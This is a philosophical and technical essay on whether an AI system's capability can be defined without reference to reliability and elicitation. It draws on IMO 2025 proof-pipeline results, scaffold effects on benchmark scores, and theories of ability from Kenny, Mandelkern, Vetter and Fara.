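# Can an AI system's "capability" be defined without reference to reliability and elicitation?

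## What a capability claim says and what a definition of it must do

The capability of an AI system is what the system can do, such as proving a theorem or repairing a faulty program. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers publish capability claims when they release a system, companies use them to decide which work to give it, and regulators use them to see where they may need to intervene. The paper describes capability tests as examining "what AI systems can and cannot do". That phrase leaves out reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts and varied conditions, and elicitation, meaning whatever people do to bring out a performance, such as careful prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. Whether a definition can omit both matters in practice, because the same system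 may pass or fail depending on how an evaluator handles them.

The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, a contest of six problems that each call for a full proof, is a clear case. Google had released its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro before the contest, so the problems could not have been in its training data. MathArena (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out, had the model write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the most promising one for human graders to mark. The model scored 31.6%, short of a bronze medal. But *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported that the same model had solved five of the six problems.

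Huang and Yang did not train Gemini 2.5 Pro further. Their prompt instructed it to put rigour ahead of reaching an answer and to acknowledge when a proof was incomplete. The model could use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) for reasoning in each query. It nearly always used them all, so a second query gave it another 32,768 to review and extend its draft. Another prompt then had the same model grade the proof, listing critical errors and gaps in the argument. The model revised the proof and graded it again, repeating this until the proof had passed five checks or the program rejected it. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" to obtain a correct solution, without fixing the number. They at first added a hint for each of two problems (use induction for one, analytic geometry for the other). Later they dropped the hints and still got proofs, but used more computation.

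The two results are not on quite the same scale, because MathArena's graders give marks for partial progress and Huang and Yang counted solved problems. But MathArena later ran Huang and Yang's published code on a contest for university students, where it also tested the model alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone, equivalent to 92nd place among 434 human contestants, and 94.5% in the pipeline, equivalent to third place.

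Huang and Yang speak of converting the model's "latent capabilities" into proofs. This implies that the model already had the capability and the first test missed it. One could equally say that the model and the pipeline have the capability together, and that the model alone lacks it. The scores fit both descriptions, so we need a definition to choose between them.

### The parts of a test

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, whose values are set during training. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns a score for every token that might come next. To get an answer from it, someone has to write a prompt, which is the text the model starts from, and a sampling procedure has to use the scores to pick tokens one at a time. Sampling usually involves chance, so the same prompt can lead to a sound proof on one run and a flawed one on the next.

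Most current systems also have a scaffold, which engineers often call a harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) defines it as everything around the model: the system prompt, the tools, how the software returns tool output, and how it trims a conversation that has grown too long. Huang and Yang's pipeline is a scaffold. Scaffolds can have a large effect in ordinary work too. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45.9% of the programming tasks in the test set SWE-bench Pro under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a smaller set of data, changes the model's parameters and so, strictly, produces a different function.

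An evaluation gives tasks to a system and applies a success condition, the rule that decides whether an attempt counts as doing the task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with their success conditions, so that different people can run the same evaluation. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the success condition. It holds only for the background conditions of the test, which are everything around the model, including the prompt, sampling settings, tools, time and computing power. The boundary between the model and the background conditions is partly a matter of convention. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to state what identifies the system under test, such as its architecture and version, separately from the context in which it runs. MathArena called the model and pipeline together the "Gemini agent", which in effect made the combination a new subject for capability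 claims.

### Wording, property and evidence

The question of whether capability can be defined without reliability and elicitation combines three questions, and people who seem to disagree may be answering different ones.

A correct definition of "capability" can perhaps omit the words "reliability" and "elicitation", but that settles little about whether capability depends on them. A dictionary may define "tall" as "of great height" without mentioning a comparison group, although people are tall only relative to some group, and a height that is tall for a six-year-old is short for an adult. The definition "what AI systems can and cannot do" may likewise be correct while leaving reliability and elicitation implicit in the word "can".

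The harder question is about the property itself, and whether what a system can do depends on how often it has to succeed and on what anybody does to help it. If no one had ever built the pipeline, would there still be a fact about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro can solve Olympiad problems?

To get evidence of what a system can do from its behaviour, a tester must choose a number of attempts and a method of elicitation. Even running it once with a one-line prompt means choosing one attempt and very little elicitation.

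Temperature shows how the answers about property and evidence can differ. A pan of water has a temperature whether or not a thermometer is in it, and physicists can define temperature as a measure of the molecules' kinetic energy, without mentioning instruments. To learn the temperature, however, somebody has to use an instrument properly. Taking the thermometer out too soon gives a wrong reading but doesn't change the water's temperature. According to the encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, Galileo measured temperature in 1592 by the contraction of air that drew water up a calibrated tube, and Fahrenheit made the mercury thermometer about a century later, both without any theory of molecular motion. So people gathered good evidence about temperature long before they could define it in the modern way, and evaluators of AI may be in a similar position.

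The physicist Percy Bridgman would have resisted the separation. His view, operationalism, holds that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it, so two kinds of thermometer strictly give two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this position as extreme and outmoded. People still assume something close to it when they treat a benchmark score as the capability itself. A strict operationalist would see no conflict in the Olympiad case, because two procedures define two capabilities. That is consistent, but it gives no guidance to someone who plans to use the model in a third way.

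The comparison with temperature does have a weak point. Physics has an account of what temperature is apart from any thermometer, whereas nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters and read off whether it can prove Olympiad theorems. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability is already relying on some theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. The simplest such theory comes from the testing of people:

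φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true score, and ε a random error that averages zero and has no connection with θ. Jo and Wilson object that AI systems break this assumption, because rewording a question or changing a setting shifts their scores systematically. For a single question *i* they therefore write

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where *x* stands for the phrasing and other features of the question, *h* for settings such as those of the sampling procedure, and *c* for the context, including the system prompt. This looks like good news for a lean definition, since θᵢ stands on its own, free of prompts and settings. But to recover it from scores Jo and Wilson have to assume that the effects of phrasing average out to zero over the "natural" ways of putting the question. Without that assumption the data cannot separate the true score from the effects of phrasing.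 Someone therefore has to decide which phrasings are natural, and elicitation has returned by that route. A defender of the lean view can answer that this is a difficulty in estimating θ and leaves open what θ is. For temperature that answer would be a good one, because a theory stands behind it. For capability the theory is still missing.

### Five tests for a definition

A definition of capability that evaluators can use should exclude luck, hold when the prompt changes, exclude success for the wrong reason, allow comparison between systems, and make claims checkable. The first three criteria come from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who call them reliability, competence versus performance, and non-coincidence. The last two are added here because of how people use capability claims. Harding and Sharadin also offer their own definition, based on what happens when a model tries.

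Harding and Sharadin's example of a program that ignores its input and strings tokens together at random shows why luck matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance that it produces one particular proof of 100 tokens is 1 in 50,000¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰. Because that chance is not zero, the program could prove every theorem that has a short proof if "can" required only that success be possible. Real tests have milder versions of the problem, such as the one-in-four chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer. Some of the models of human testing that Jo and Wilson review give each question a guess probability, for people who lack the skill but answer correctly, and a slip probability, for people who have the skill but answer incorrectly. A definition has to discount guesses without treating every slip as an incapacity. Harding and Sharadin's requirement is about evidence. They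 say that the more reliably a model does something, other things being equal, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. That wording leaves open whether reliability is part of the ability.

The demand that a capability survive a change of prompt rests on a distinction that Noam Chomsky made familiar in linguistics, between what a speaker knows and what the speaker produces on a given occasion. A pianist with cold hands plays badly but has not forgotten how to play. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the system has to work out as it plays. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scores 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of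 the record once it grew too long, while OpenAI's kept the reasoning and summarised the record. It would be odd to say that the model lost an ability each time the scaffold discarded this information. Still, the demand cannot apply to every change of prompt, because a prompt that contains the finished proof would let almost any model succeed. Huang and Yang's early hints show that the line between bringing out an ability and supplying part of the answer is not always clear.

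Unlike luck, success for the wrong reason may happen every time. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Memorised answers are the usual form of this problem. Balunović and colleagues found strong signs that models had been trained on the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and Huang and Yang cite a finding that 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 edition had close analogues online beforehand. Repeated attempts would not expose memorisation, since a model that has memorised the answer key will succeed every time. MathArena addressed this by using new problems.

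Comparisons of capability scores easily go wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made the same comparison and explains that the two scores came from different scaffolds. With the scaffold that produced the 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. But equal conditions are not obviously fair. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, distinguishes how models compare under one minimal interface from how well each performs with the features its developer designed for it, and commits to reporting both results. François Chollet of ARC Prize had earlier acknowledged, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that using different settings for different developers raises a problem of parity,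 but he accepted this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The choice of scaffold affects some model comparisons much more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. The agreement coefficient was 0.852 on one benchmark but only 0.151 on another, where changing the scaffold alone could change which model looked best. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether systems can organise scattered information, the choice of scaffold moved the average score by less than one point, while the models' averages differed by up to 27.2 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that the direction of the effect changes from model to model, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction.

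A definition of capability should let people find out that a claim is false as well as that it is true. Huang and Yang published their prompts and code, so MathArena could repeat the exercise on another contest. But the number of runs was left open. If a later evaluator runs the pipeline ten times on one of the five problems and gets no proof, they can't determine from "some number of times" whether the result contradicts the original claim or whether an eleventh run might have vindicated it.

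The tests for luck and for a change of prompt both favour including reliability and elicitation in the definition, because excluding luck seems to require some rate of success and surviving a change of prompt seems to require some range of permitted prompts. Someone defending a definition without those terms may contest both tests. They can say that the random program is disqualified because nothing in its workings has any bearing on mathematics, and that its very low success rate is only a symptom. A mathematician who proves one great theorem in a lifetime of trying was able to prove it, and nobody asks for a second proof. This seems a fair point, and it shows that rarity and luck are different things. On prompts, the defender can say that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and Gemini 2.5 Pro in its pipeline are two systems, each with its own capability, so nothing has to survive the change from one to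 the other. This second reply has a more serious drawback. If every new prompt makes a new system, a test under one prompt gives no reason to expect anything under the next.

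## Defining capability with neither a success rate nor a method of elicitation

The simplest definition that mentions neither a success rate nor elicitation is that a system can do X if there is some circumstance in which it does X. One success is enough to show a capability, which seems right for a mathematician who proves a single great theorem. A system that fails when given a bad prompt still has the capability if it succeeds in some other circumstance. The definition also suits a common worry about safety. Someone who fears that a model might print working instructions for a nerve agent wants to know whether it ever could, and would find little reassurance in hearing that it usually doesn't.

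By the possibility definition, Harding and Sharadin's random program, UNIFORM, can answer questions, translate Homer and write an operating system, because some possible run produces each of these outputs. But even a correct answer only ten tokens long would take it about 10⁴⁷ attempts on average to find, or around 3 × 10³⁰ years at a billion attempts a second.

Nobody would deploy UNIFORM, but ordinary language models share the feature that causes the trouble. The usual sampling procedure turns a model's scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

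pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token *i*, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours high scores. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token has some chance of coming next, however low its score. Suppose that at each of ten steps a model scores the right token 10 points below the top-scoring token, which is wrong. With T set to 1, the right token has a chance of at most e⁻¹⁰ at each step, about 1 in 22,000, and the whole answer has a chance of at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 in 10⁴⁴. By the possibility definition, this model can answer the question too. So can every other language model whose maximum output is long enough to fit the answer, so the definition is useless for comparing them.

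Engineers often use other sampling rules. Some keep only the few highest-scoring tokens at each step, and greedy decoding always takes the top one, so most strings have no chance of being produced. But sampling settings are background conditions, so "some circumstance" covers all of them, including plain softmax sampling. A defender of the possibility definition who wants to exclude flukes by ruling out plain sampling therefore has to say which settings count, and that is a decision about elicitation.

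The other repair is to set a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how reinforcement learning changes the reasoning of language models, sorts tasks by the probability that the model solves them. Below a bound ε, close to zero, the paper treats success as statistically impossible. Above a higher bound δ, set to exclude "lucky guesses", the model has the capability. This deals with UNIFORM, but it defines capability by a success rate. Using only the lower bound would have the same problem, because someone must still decide how small a probability counts as zero. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts on average, a tester will almost certainly see no successes in a hundred attempts but about a thousand in a billion.

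The possibility definition is still useful for denials. If a system cannot do X in this sense, no prompt, setting or run of luck will produce X, which is the strongest denial available. Sometimes a system's design alone proves this. For example, a model limited to 1,000 output tokens cannot print a 2,000-token proof in one response. The definition is much less useful for assertions, even in the nerve agent case, because UNIFORM could also print the instructions and nobody considers it dangerous.

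### Kenny's darts and cards

A better account of which circumstances count might be enough to fix the definition. We already restrict possibility in other areas, as when we call something physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the general form of such a view: someone is able to do A if they do A in some possible situation that meets a condition C. Rival theories fill in C differently. In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that no choice of C would work, because ability does not obey the logic of possibility.

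Kenny first argues from flukes that ability is not the kind of possibility that covers everything that actually happens. If it were, anyone who does a thing would be able to do it. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime and still lack the ability to hit it.

One answer comes from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Logicians write the principle that whatever happens is possible as A → ◇A, where ◇ means "it is possible that". Many systems of modal logic include this principle, but a weaker system called K does not. In K, the actual situation need not be among those that count as possible. One can therefore say that the lucky throw happened in a situation that does not meet C. But C must then exclude lucky situations, so we still have to say what makes a success lucky.

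The second argument uses a pack of cards whose faces Kenny cannot see. He says that he can, on request, pick a card that is either red or black, since any card will do, but he cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one. Now suppose that being able to do something means doing it in some situation that meets C. Then there is a situation meeting C in which he picks a card that is either red or black. If that card is red, he can pick a red card, and if it is black, he can pick a black card. Either way, he would have an ability that he lacks. The principle behind this, ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B), is provable even in K, so retreating to K does not avoid the problem. Kenny concluded that "ability is not any kind of possibility".

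The card case has an exact counterpart in AI testing. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions can always give an answer that is either right or wrong, but it cannot give the right answer on request. It cannot give the wrong answer on request either, since answering wrongly every time would also require knowing the right answers.

Mark Brown's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, uses sets of possible situations. Roughly, a person is able to do A if there is a suitable set of situations in all of which they do A. When Kenny reaches for a card, the relevant set includes situations in which the card is red and others in which it is black. He picks a red or black card in all of them, so he has the ability to do that. No suitable set contains only red cards, so he lacks the ability to pick a red one. The darts player also fails this test, because most situations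 close to the lucky throw are misses. This is probably the right kind of repair, but it makes reliability part of the definition by requiring success across a range of similar situations.

Another reply concerns the word "can". David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer held that C depends on the speaker's context. Suppose a thief has taken Jane's bicycle. She can ride a bike if we are discussing her balance and training, but not if we are discussing how she will get home tonight. This is a good account of how people talk, and it explains why two evaluators may disagree about a model without either being wrong. It does not answer the card argument, which can be repeated within any single context. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea of capability as a property of the system, since it would be strange if what Jane is able to do depended on what other people were discussing. For an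 evaluator, this means that "the model can do X" is incomplete until the context supplies the background conditions.

Many philosophers explain both of Kenny's cases by saying that ability requires control. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues against this. Susie, a five-year-old, throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. It is natural to say there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because we are certain that she has no control over where the dart goes. To distinguish the chance that she is able to hit the bullseye from the chance that she will hit it, Mandelkern supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she hits it falls to 0.05%, while the chance that she is able to seems to stay at 0.1%. Similarly, he argues that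 there is a 50% chance that a player can draw a red card, so we should not assert that she can, but it doesn't follow that she can't.

Mandelkern's evidence is his own judgment and some informal polling, but his examples are persuasive. They support the claim that someone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it. That claim is about a particular throw at a particular time. For general abilities, Mandelkern accepts Kenny's point and says that one success "obviously doesn't show that you can do it in general". Capability claims about AI are almost always general. No evaluation is needed to establish that a model that has just proved a theorem was able to prove it on that run.

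Mandelkern doesn't rescue the possibility definition either. We are practically certain that Susie hits the bullseye on some possible throw, so if ability were bare possibility, the chance that she is able to hit it would be close to 100%. He favours an analysis in terms of what happens when she tries, which the next section discusses. His examples do suggest a new way to keep reliability out of the definition. One could say that "can" on a single run involves no rate, and that the success rate is our degree of confidence that the system can do the task this time. That is coherent, but anyone making a general claim about many runs must then say on how many of them the system can do the task.

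Another of Mandelkern's cases bears on elicitation. Jim faces ten buttons, one of which turns on the autopilot, and he doesn't know which. There seem to be two good answers to how likely it is that he can turn it on: 10%, his chance of success if he tries, and 100%, because one of the buttons works and he is certainly able to press it. A model with an undiscovered good prompt is much like the panel of buttons. Any user could type the text that would bring out the proof, but nobody knows what it is. *Ability, control, and chance* holds that "ability" has a weaker and a stronger sense, and that only the stronger requires control, of a kind that depends on knowledge. If so, a capability claim in the stronger sense is partly about what someone knows how to elicit.

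### The system as it stands

A narrower definition counts only ordinary circumstances, so a system can do X if it does X as it stands, without special prompting, tools or further training. The definition is attractive because it describes what a customer will get and avoids speculation about hidden abilities. It also excludes UNIFORM, which will not produce a correct ten-token answer in any test that people could run.

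The difficulty is that a language model produces no output without a prompt and a sampling rule. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that even the simplest use combines the model with some elicitation protocol. A product such as a chat assistant has a clearer default, because the company has fixed the system prompt and the sampling settings, but the user still chooses how to word the request.

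Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" correctly but, when asked for the total of twenty-three and thirty-four, replies with another arithmetic question. Both requests are ordinary. Under the default definition, the model can add when it gets the first request and cannot add when it gets the second, although its parameters have not changed. Treating adding when asked in digits and adding when asked in words as two capabilities would avoid the contradiction, but there would then be as many capabilities as phrasings, and we could infer nothing about one from testing another.

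People who diagnose models professionally avoid reading a single failure this way. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which uses test results to decide what further training a model needs, notes that a model may fail an item it has the capability to do because the wording is ambiguous, the sampling went wrong on that run, or the software that extracts the answer misread it. The paper therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. That solves the problem of phrasing, but "stable" is a reliability condition, and someone has to decide which items are similar.

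Deliberate changes to a system cause more trouble for the default definition. Anwar and colleagues note that safety training often works by suppressing a capability, which would make it look absent on a benchmark. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together cannot produce such output, but it seems wrong to say that the model itself has lost the ability, because removing the filter would bring the output back without teaching the model anything. Under the default definition, the capability would appear or disappear whenever someone switched the filter off or on.

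A defender could sensibly read "as it stands" as covering all the ways ordinary users phrase their requests, but the definition would then include a permitted range of prompts. It would also need a success rate, because most systems will succeed on some phrasings and fail on others, and the defender would have to say what share is enough.

The default definition works well for describing a product in normal use. A hospital that will run an assistant with fixed settings, for staff untrained in prompting, has good reason to ask what the assistant does under those conditions. The hospital would be measuring propensity as well as capability, since a system that refuses a request looks the same from outside as one that cannot fulfil it. It would learn little about what a determined user could get from the same model.

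### A computation inside the system

In the previous section, the defender of a lean definition said that the random program is disqualified because nothing in its workings relates to mathematics. This suggests defining capability by mechanism. On this definition, a system can do X if its internals contain a computation that does X, even when that computation is inactive. This fits ordinary machines well. A pocket calculator can add because of how its circuits work, even while it sits in a drawer. The definition would also explain why a clumsy prompt does not remove a capability and why a memorised answer is not evidence of one.

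Anwar and colleagues offer two ways to make claims of this sort precise. Their "domain conceptualization" compares the whole model with a target function:

f|A ≈ g

The formula means that the model *f* approximately agrees with the function *g* on the set of inputs *A*. If *g* is addition and *A* is the whole numbers, the model has the capability to add whole numbers. This claim is more informative than a benchmark score because it specifies the inputs it covers, including untested ones. In principle, mathematical results about how smoothly the model's outputs change could extend the findings from a finite set of tests to all of *A*.

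But the formula includes both reliability and elicitation, which a lean definition is meant to leave out. The sign ≈ stands for some tolerance, and when answers are either right or wrong, the obvious tolerance is a permitted error rate. A language model takes text as input, so the set *A* has to contain texts, and choosing *A* means choosing which phrasings the model must handle. The formula also treats the model as if it returned one answer per input, which requires a sampling rule. The paper itself describes *A* as a set of inputs over which the model "reliably exhibits a capability".

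The "internal computations conceptualization" looks more promising for a lean definition because it does not depend on the model's final output, but it still has to specify accuracy. It identifies a capability with a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. On this view, a model has the capability for addition if it contains a circuit that can add, even if that circuit is seldom or never switched on. This definition still uses the word "can", and explaining what it means for a circuit to be able to add requires stating which numbers it handles and how accurately. That applies the same formula, f|A ≈ g, to part of the network.

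One could define capability as exact agreement with the correct answers, without mentioning a success rate. A circuit without random sampling gives the same output every time, and if it adds all pairs of two-digit numbers correctly, its success rate on them is 100%. This definition would work for a calculator. But trained networks are rarely this exact, and if a circuit gets 97% of the sums right, we still have to decide whether it is an adder with faults or something else.

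A more interesting problem is that large networks contain a vast number of possible circuits. A network with a million connections has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets of connections, a number with about 300,000 digits. A table of sums for two single digits has 100 entries. If each entry could be anything from 0 to 18, there would be 19¹⁰⁰ possible tables, a number with only 128 digits. Not every subset computes something different, but there are so many that it would not be surprising if one produced the correct table in a network that had never learned arithmetic. This is the same problem as UNIFORM's, except that the luck is in the choice of connections rather than in the run.

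The natural way to exclude such accidents is to require that the circuit's result affect the model's answer for at least some inputs. This requirement is reasonable and also separates a real adder from an arbitrary selection of connections, but it makes the definition depend on what activates the circuit. A circuit that affects the answer whenever the prompt contains a worked example is probably a capability of the present model, while one that would do so only if an engineer rewired the network hardly is. Other circuits fall between these cases because only a strange prompt or a little fine-tuning would activate them, and for these the definition needs a rule about permitted elicitation.

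Some capabilities may not correspond to any circuit. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced its Olympiad proofs by writing a draft, reading it back, listing the faults and trying again. Much of that computation ran through text outside the network, so there may be no part of the model that proves the theorem on its own. There is also no single function *g* to compare with, since a theorem has many acceptable proofs, and we need a success condition to specify which texts count.

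Researchers can seldom apply the definition yet. Anwar and colleagues say that circuit analysis has given conclusive evidence for specific capabilities, but that technical problems may limit its use. The approach is still valuable where behaviour is a poor guide to capability. If a model has stopped giving dangerous advice after safety training, a developer who found the relevant circuit intact would learn that fine-tuning could restore the advice. Searching the model's internals could also help show whether a long prompt has drawn on an existing capability or taught the model something new.

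### A power without a trigger

Activating conditions were a problem for the mechanism definition, which raises the question of whether a capability must have any. Philosophers usually describe a disposition, such as fragility, by a trigger and a result: a fragile glass breaks if struck. For abilities, the obvious trigger is trying, but Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives examples that do not fit. A brilliant poet sits at her desk for days and produces nothing, then a poem comes to her while she is washing the dishes. A cyclist keeps her balance with small movements that she could not make on purpose. Both have the ability, although trying seldom or never triggers it.

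Defining an ability as success whenever one performs the act works no better. Anyone who raises an arm has succeeded in raising it, so the condition holds trivially, even for someone who is paralysed. Vetter suspects that the fault lies in tying an ability to something else, whether an attempt or a success. If that is right, it is the best philosophical argument for a lean definition.

Wildman's *Potential problems?* summarises Vetter's own theory of possibility, which does without triggers. Its basic notion is potentiality, and one potentiality differs from another only in its manifestation, which is what happens when it shows itself. A vase's potentiality to break is the same whether a blow, a fall or a soprano's high note would break it. Vetter adopted this view because nobody had managed to list the right triggers for all and only the fragile things. It is similarly hard to list the right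 prompts for a language model. On Vetter's view, a capability for proving theorems would be a potentiality to produce proofs, and its definition would not mention prompts.

On this theory almost everything can break, including the Golden Gate Bridge, but the vase has the potentiality to a higher degree. For Vetter, a thing is breakable if it has any potentiality to break, however slight, and fragile only if the degree exceeds a threshold that the context sets. If "capable" works like "breakable", then UNIFORM is capable of proving theorems. If it works like "fragile", we need a threshold, and the obvious way to measure the degree for a system that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails is by its success rate.

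The threshold would also account for Kenny's cards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vetter takes potentialities to obey the principles that Kenny used against possibility. The player therefore has a potentiality to draw a red card, and we need another reason for denying that she can. Degrees could supply it. Her potentiality to draw a red or black card is complete, while those for red and for black are each about half. If the context requires a degree above a half, we get Kenny's verdicts. Vetter's *‘Can’ without Possible Worlds* treats the way "can" varies with context as a central challenge for this kind of theory and tries to meet it.

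Wildman shows that degrees are hard to define without bringing triggers back. Suppose we measure a degree by the proportion of possible situations in which the thing happens. A king cobra kills 50% of the humans it bites, and an artificial cobra, containing tiny machines of human design, kills 45%, so the natural snake is more venomous. But the natural snake exists in many possible situations where there are no humans to bite, whereas the artificial one exists only where humans have been around to build it. The artificial snake therefore kills humans in a larger share of the situations in which it exists, and the measure wrongly ranks it as more venomous.

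The same thing would happen with AI systems. A general assistant might prove 50% of the theorems it is given, and a specialised program 45%. The assistant spends most of its possible runs on emails and recipes, so the specialised program produces proofs in a larger share of its runs. The obvious correction is to count only the runs in which somebody asks for a proof, just as one would count only the bites, but this makes being asked a triggering condition. Vetter can avoid that by treating degrees as basic rather than defining them through proportions, which Wildman grants would block the objection. But then an evaluator cannot use the theory to find out which system has the capability to the higher degree. Vetter herself doubts that dropping the trigger gives a better framework for a dispositional account of abilities.

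Potentiality is most useful for describing a capability before anyone knows how to elicit it. A model's training data or its skill at related tasks may give a safety team good reason to think it could design a pathogen, even though the team has found no prompt that makes it do so. Calling this a potentiality of unknown degree is accurate, and safer than recording that the model cannot do it. Once the team has to say how large the danger is, it will need to know what triggers the capability and how often the model succeeds.

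## Defining capability by what happens when the system tries

Philosophers who think that an ability needs a trigger have usually chosen trying. David Hume described liberty in 1748 as a power to act or not act according to what we will, and G. E. Moore revived the idea in 1912. Its simplest modern form, the conditional analysis, is:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

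The definition mentions neither a success rate nor elicitation, and it handles luck better than bare possibility does. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, compare two things that Susie, the child who throws darts wildly, might do: hit the bullseye, or say "The world is everything that is the case". Either would be odd for a small child, but she would say the sentence if she tried, whereas she might not hit the bullseye. The conditional analysis therefore implies that she can say the sentence but leaves it uncertain whether she can hit the bullseye, which matches what most people would say.

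### A missed putt and a bowl of red candy

A good golfer misses an easy putt. She was surely able to sink it, yet it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, because she did try. The formal version of the analysis shows why this problem is hard to avoid. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the closest possible situation in which P is true, meaning the one most like the actual situation. For ability, this gives:

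S can do A ⇔ S does A in the closest situation in which S tries to do A

Nothing is more like the actual situation than itself, so once S has tried, the result of that one attempt determines whether S has the capability. An evaluator who applied this definition to a language model would run it once, and whether the model had the capability could depend on chance in the sampling.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 example shows the opposite problem. A man is offered a bowl of small red candies but cannot bring himself to touch one, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since nothing is wrong with his hands. The conditional is true, but he is unable to take the candy. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss a similar case, in which a woman, Betty, is in a coma. She would have to be awake to try to raise her arm, and if she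 were awake she would succeed, so the conditional analysis implies that she can raise it now.

A common reply to the golf example distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is far from any court and has no racket still has the general ability to serve. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racket, she also has the specific ability, because she is in a position to serve then and there. If the conditional analysis covers only specific ability, one can say that the golfer lacked the specific ability to sink that putt but kept the general ability to sink putts like it. Vetter and Jaster point out that anyone who defends the analysis this way has to say that if you try to pick up a coin and it slips from your fingers, you were unable to pick it up. The reply also doesn't help with the case of the man with the candy, because he lacks both the general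 and the specific ability to take one.

Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, argues that we always judge a general ability against some set of hypothetical circumstances, which speakers seldom state. Someone who says "I can play tennis" doesn't mean that they can play in a sandstorm. Kittle imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal of any kind, Marty needs classical music of any kind, and Margot can use any music at all. All four have the general ability even when no music is playing, but Margot's extends over a much wider range of circumstances than Marvin's. In another paper, Kittle includes the circumstances in the definition, so that an ability consists of a trigger, a result and a set of circumstances.

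Language models differ in the same way. One model may prove theorems only inside a carefully written pipeline, as Marvin needs his song, while another proves them in response to almost any request. "It can prove theorems" is true of both, but a teacher who plans to let students use a model would want to know which kind it is.

### Repairs to the conditional analysis

Michael Fara's 2008 repair treats abilities as dispositions. A glass packed in styrofoam would not break if struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packaging masks its fragility. A rocking boat can mask a gymnast's ability to do a handstand in the same way. Fara therefore proposed that people are able to do A in certain circumstances if they are disposed to do A when they try to in those circumstances. The good golfer still has that disposition after one miss.

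Fara dealt with the candy case by arguing that nothing has a disposition to respond to a trigger that cannot occur. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, because nobody can drop it, and a man who cannot try to take the candy has no disposition to take it if he tries. Randolph Clarke objected that salt in an unbreakable container would then stop being soluble, which is hard to believe. Vetter and Jaster agree with Clarke about salt but think that abilities are different, because someone who has an ability must also be able to start the action. They imagine that Betty's coma leaves her mental machinery intact but prevents any thought from starting it. There is a good sense in which she cannot add 279 and 315 in her head, although the machinery for adding still works. A model with a sound addition circuit that no prompt activates is in much the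 same state.

Calling an ability a "disposition" also implies a success rate. Vetter and Jaster note that something disposed to respond to a trigger must do so fairly reliably across a range of situations. But Usain Bolt was able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, his world record, even though he almost always failed to do it when he tried. Under Fara's definition, either Bolt lacked this ability or the required reliability, for which the definition gives no figure, can be very low.

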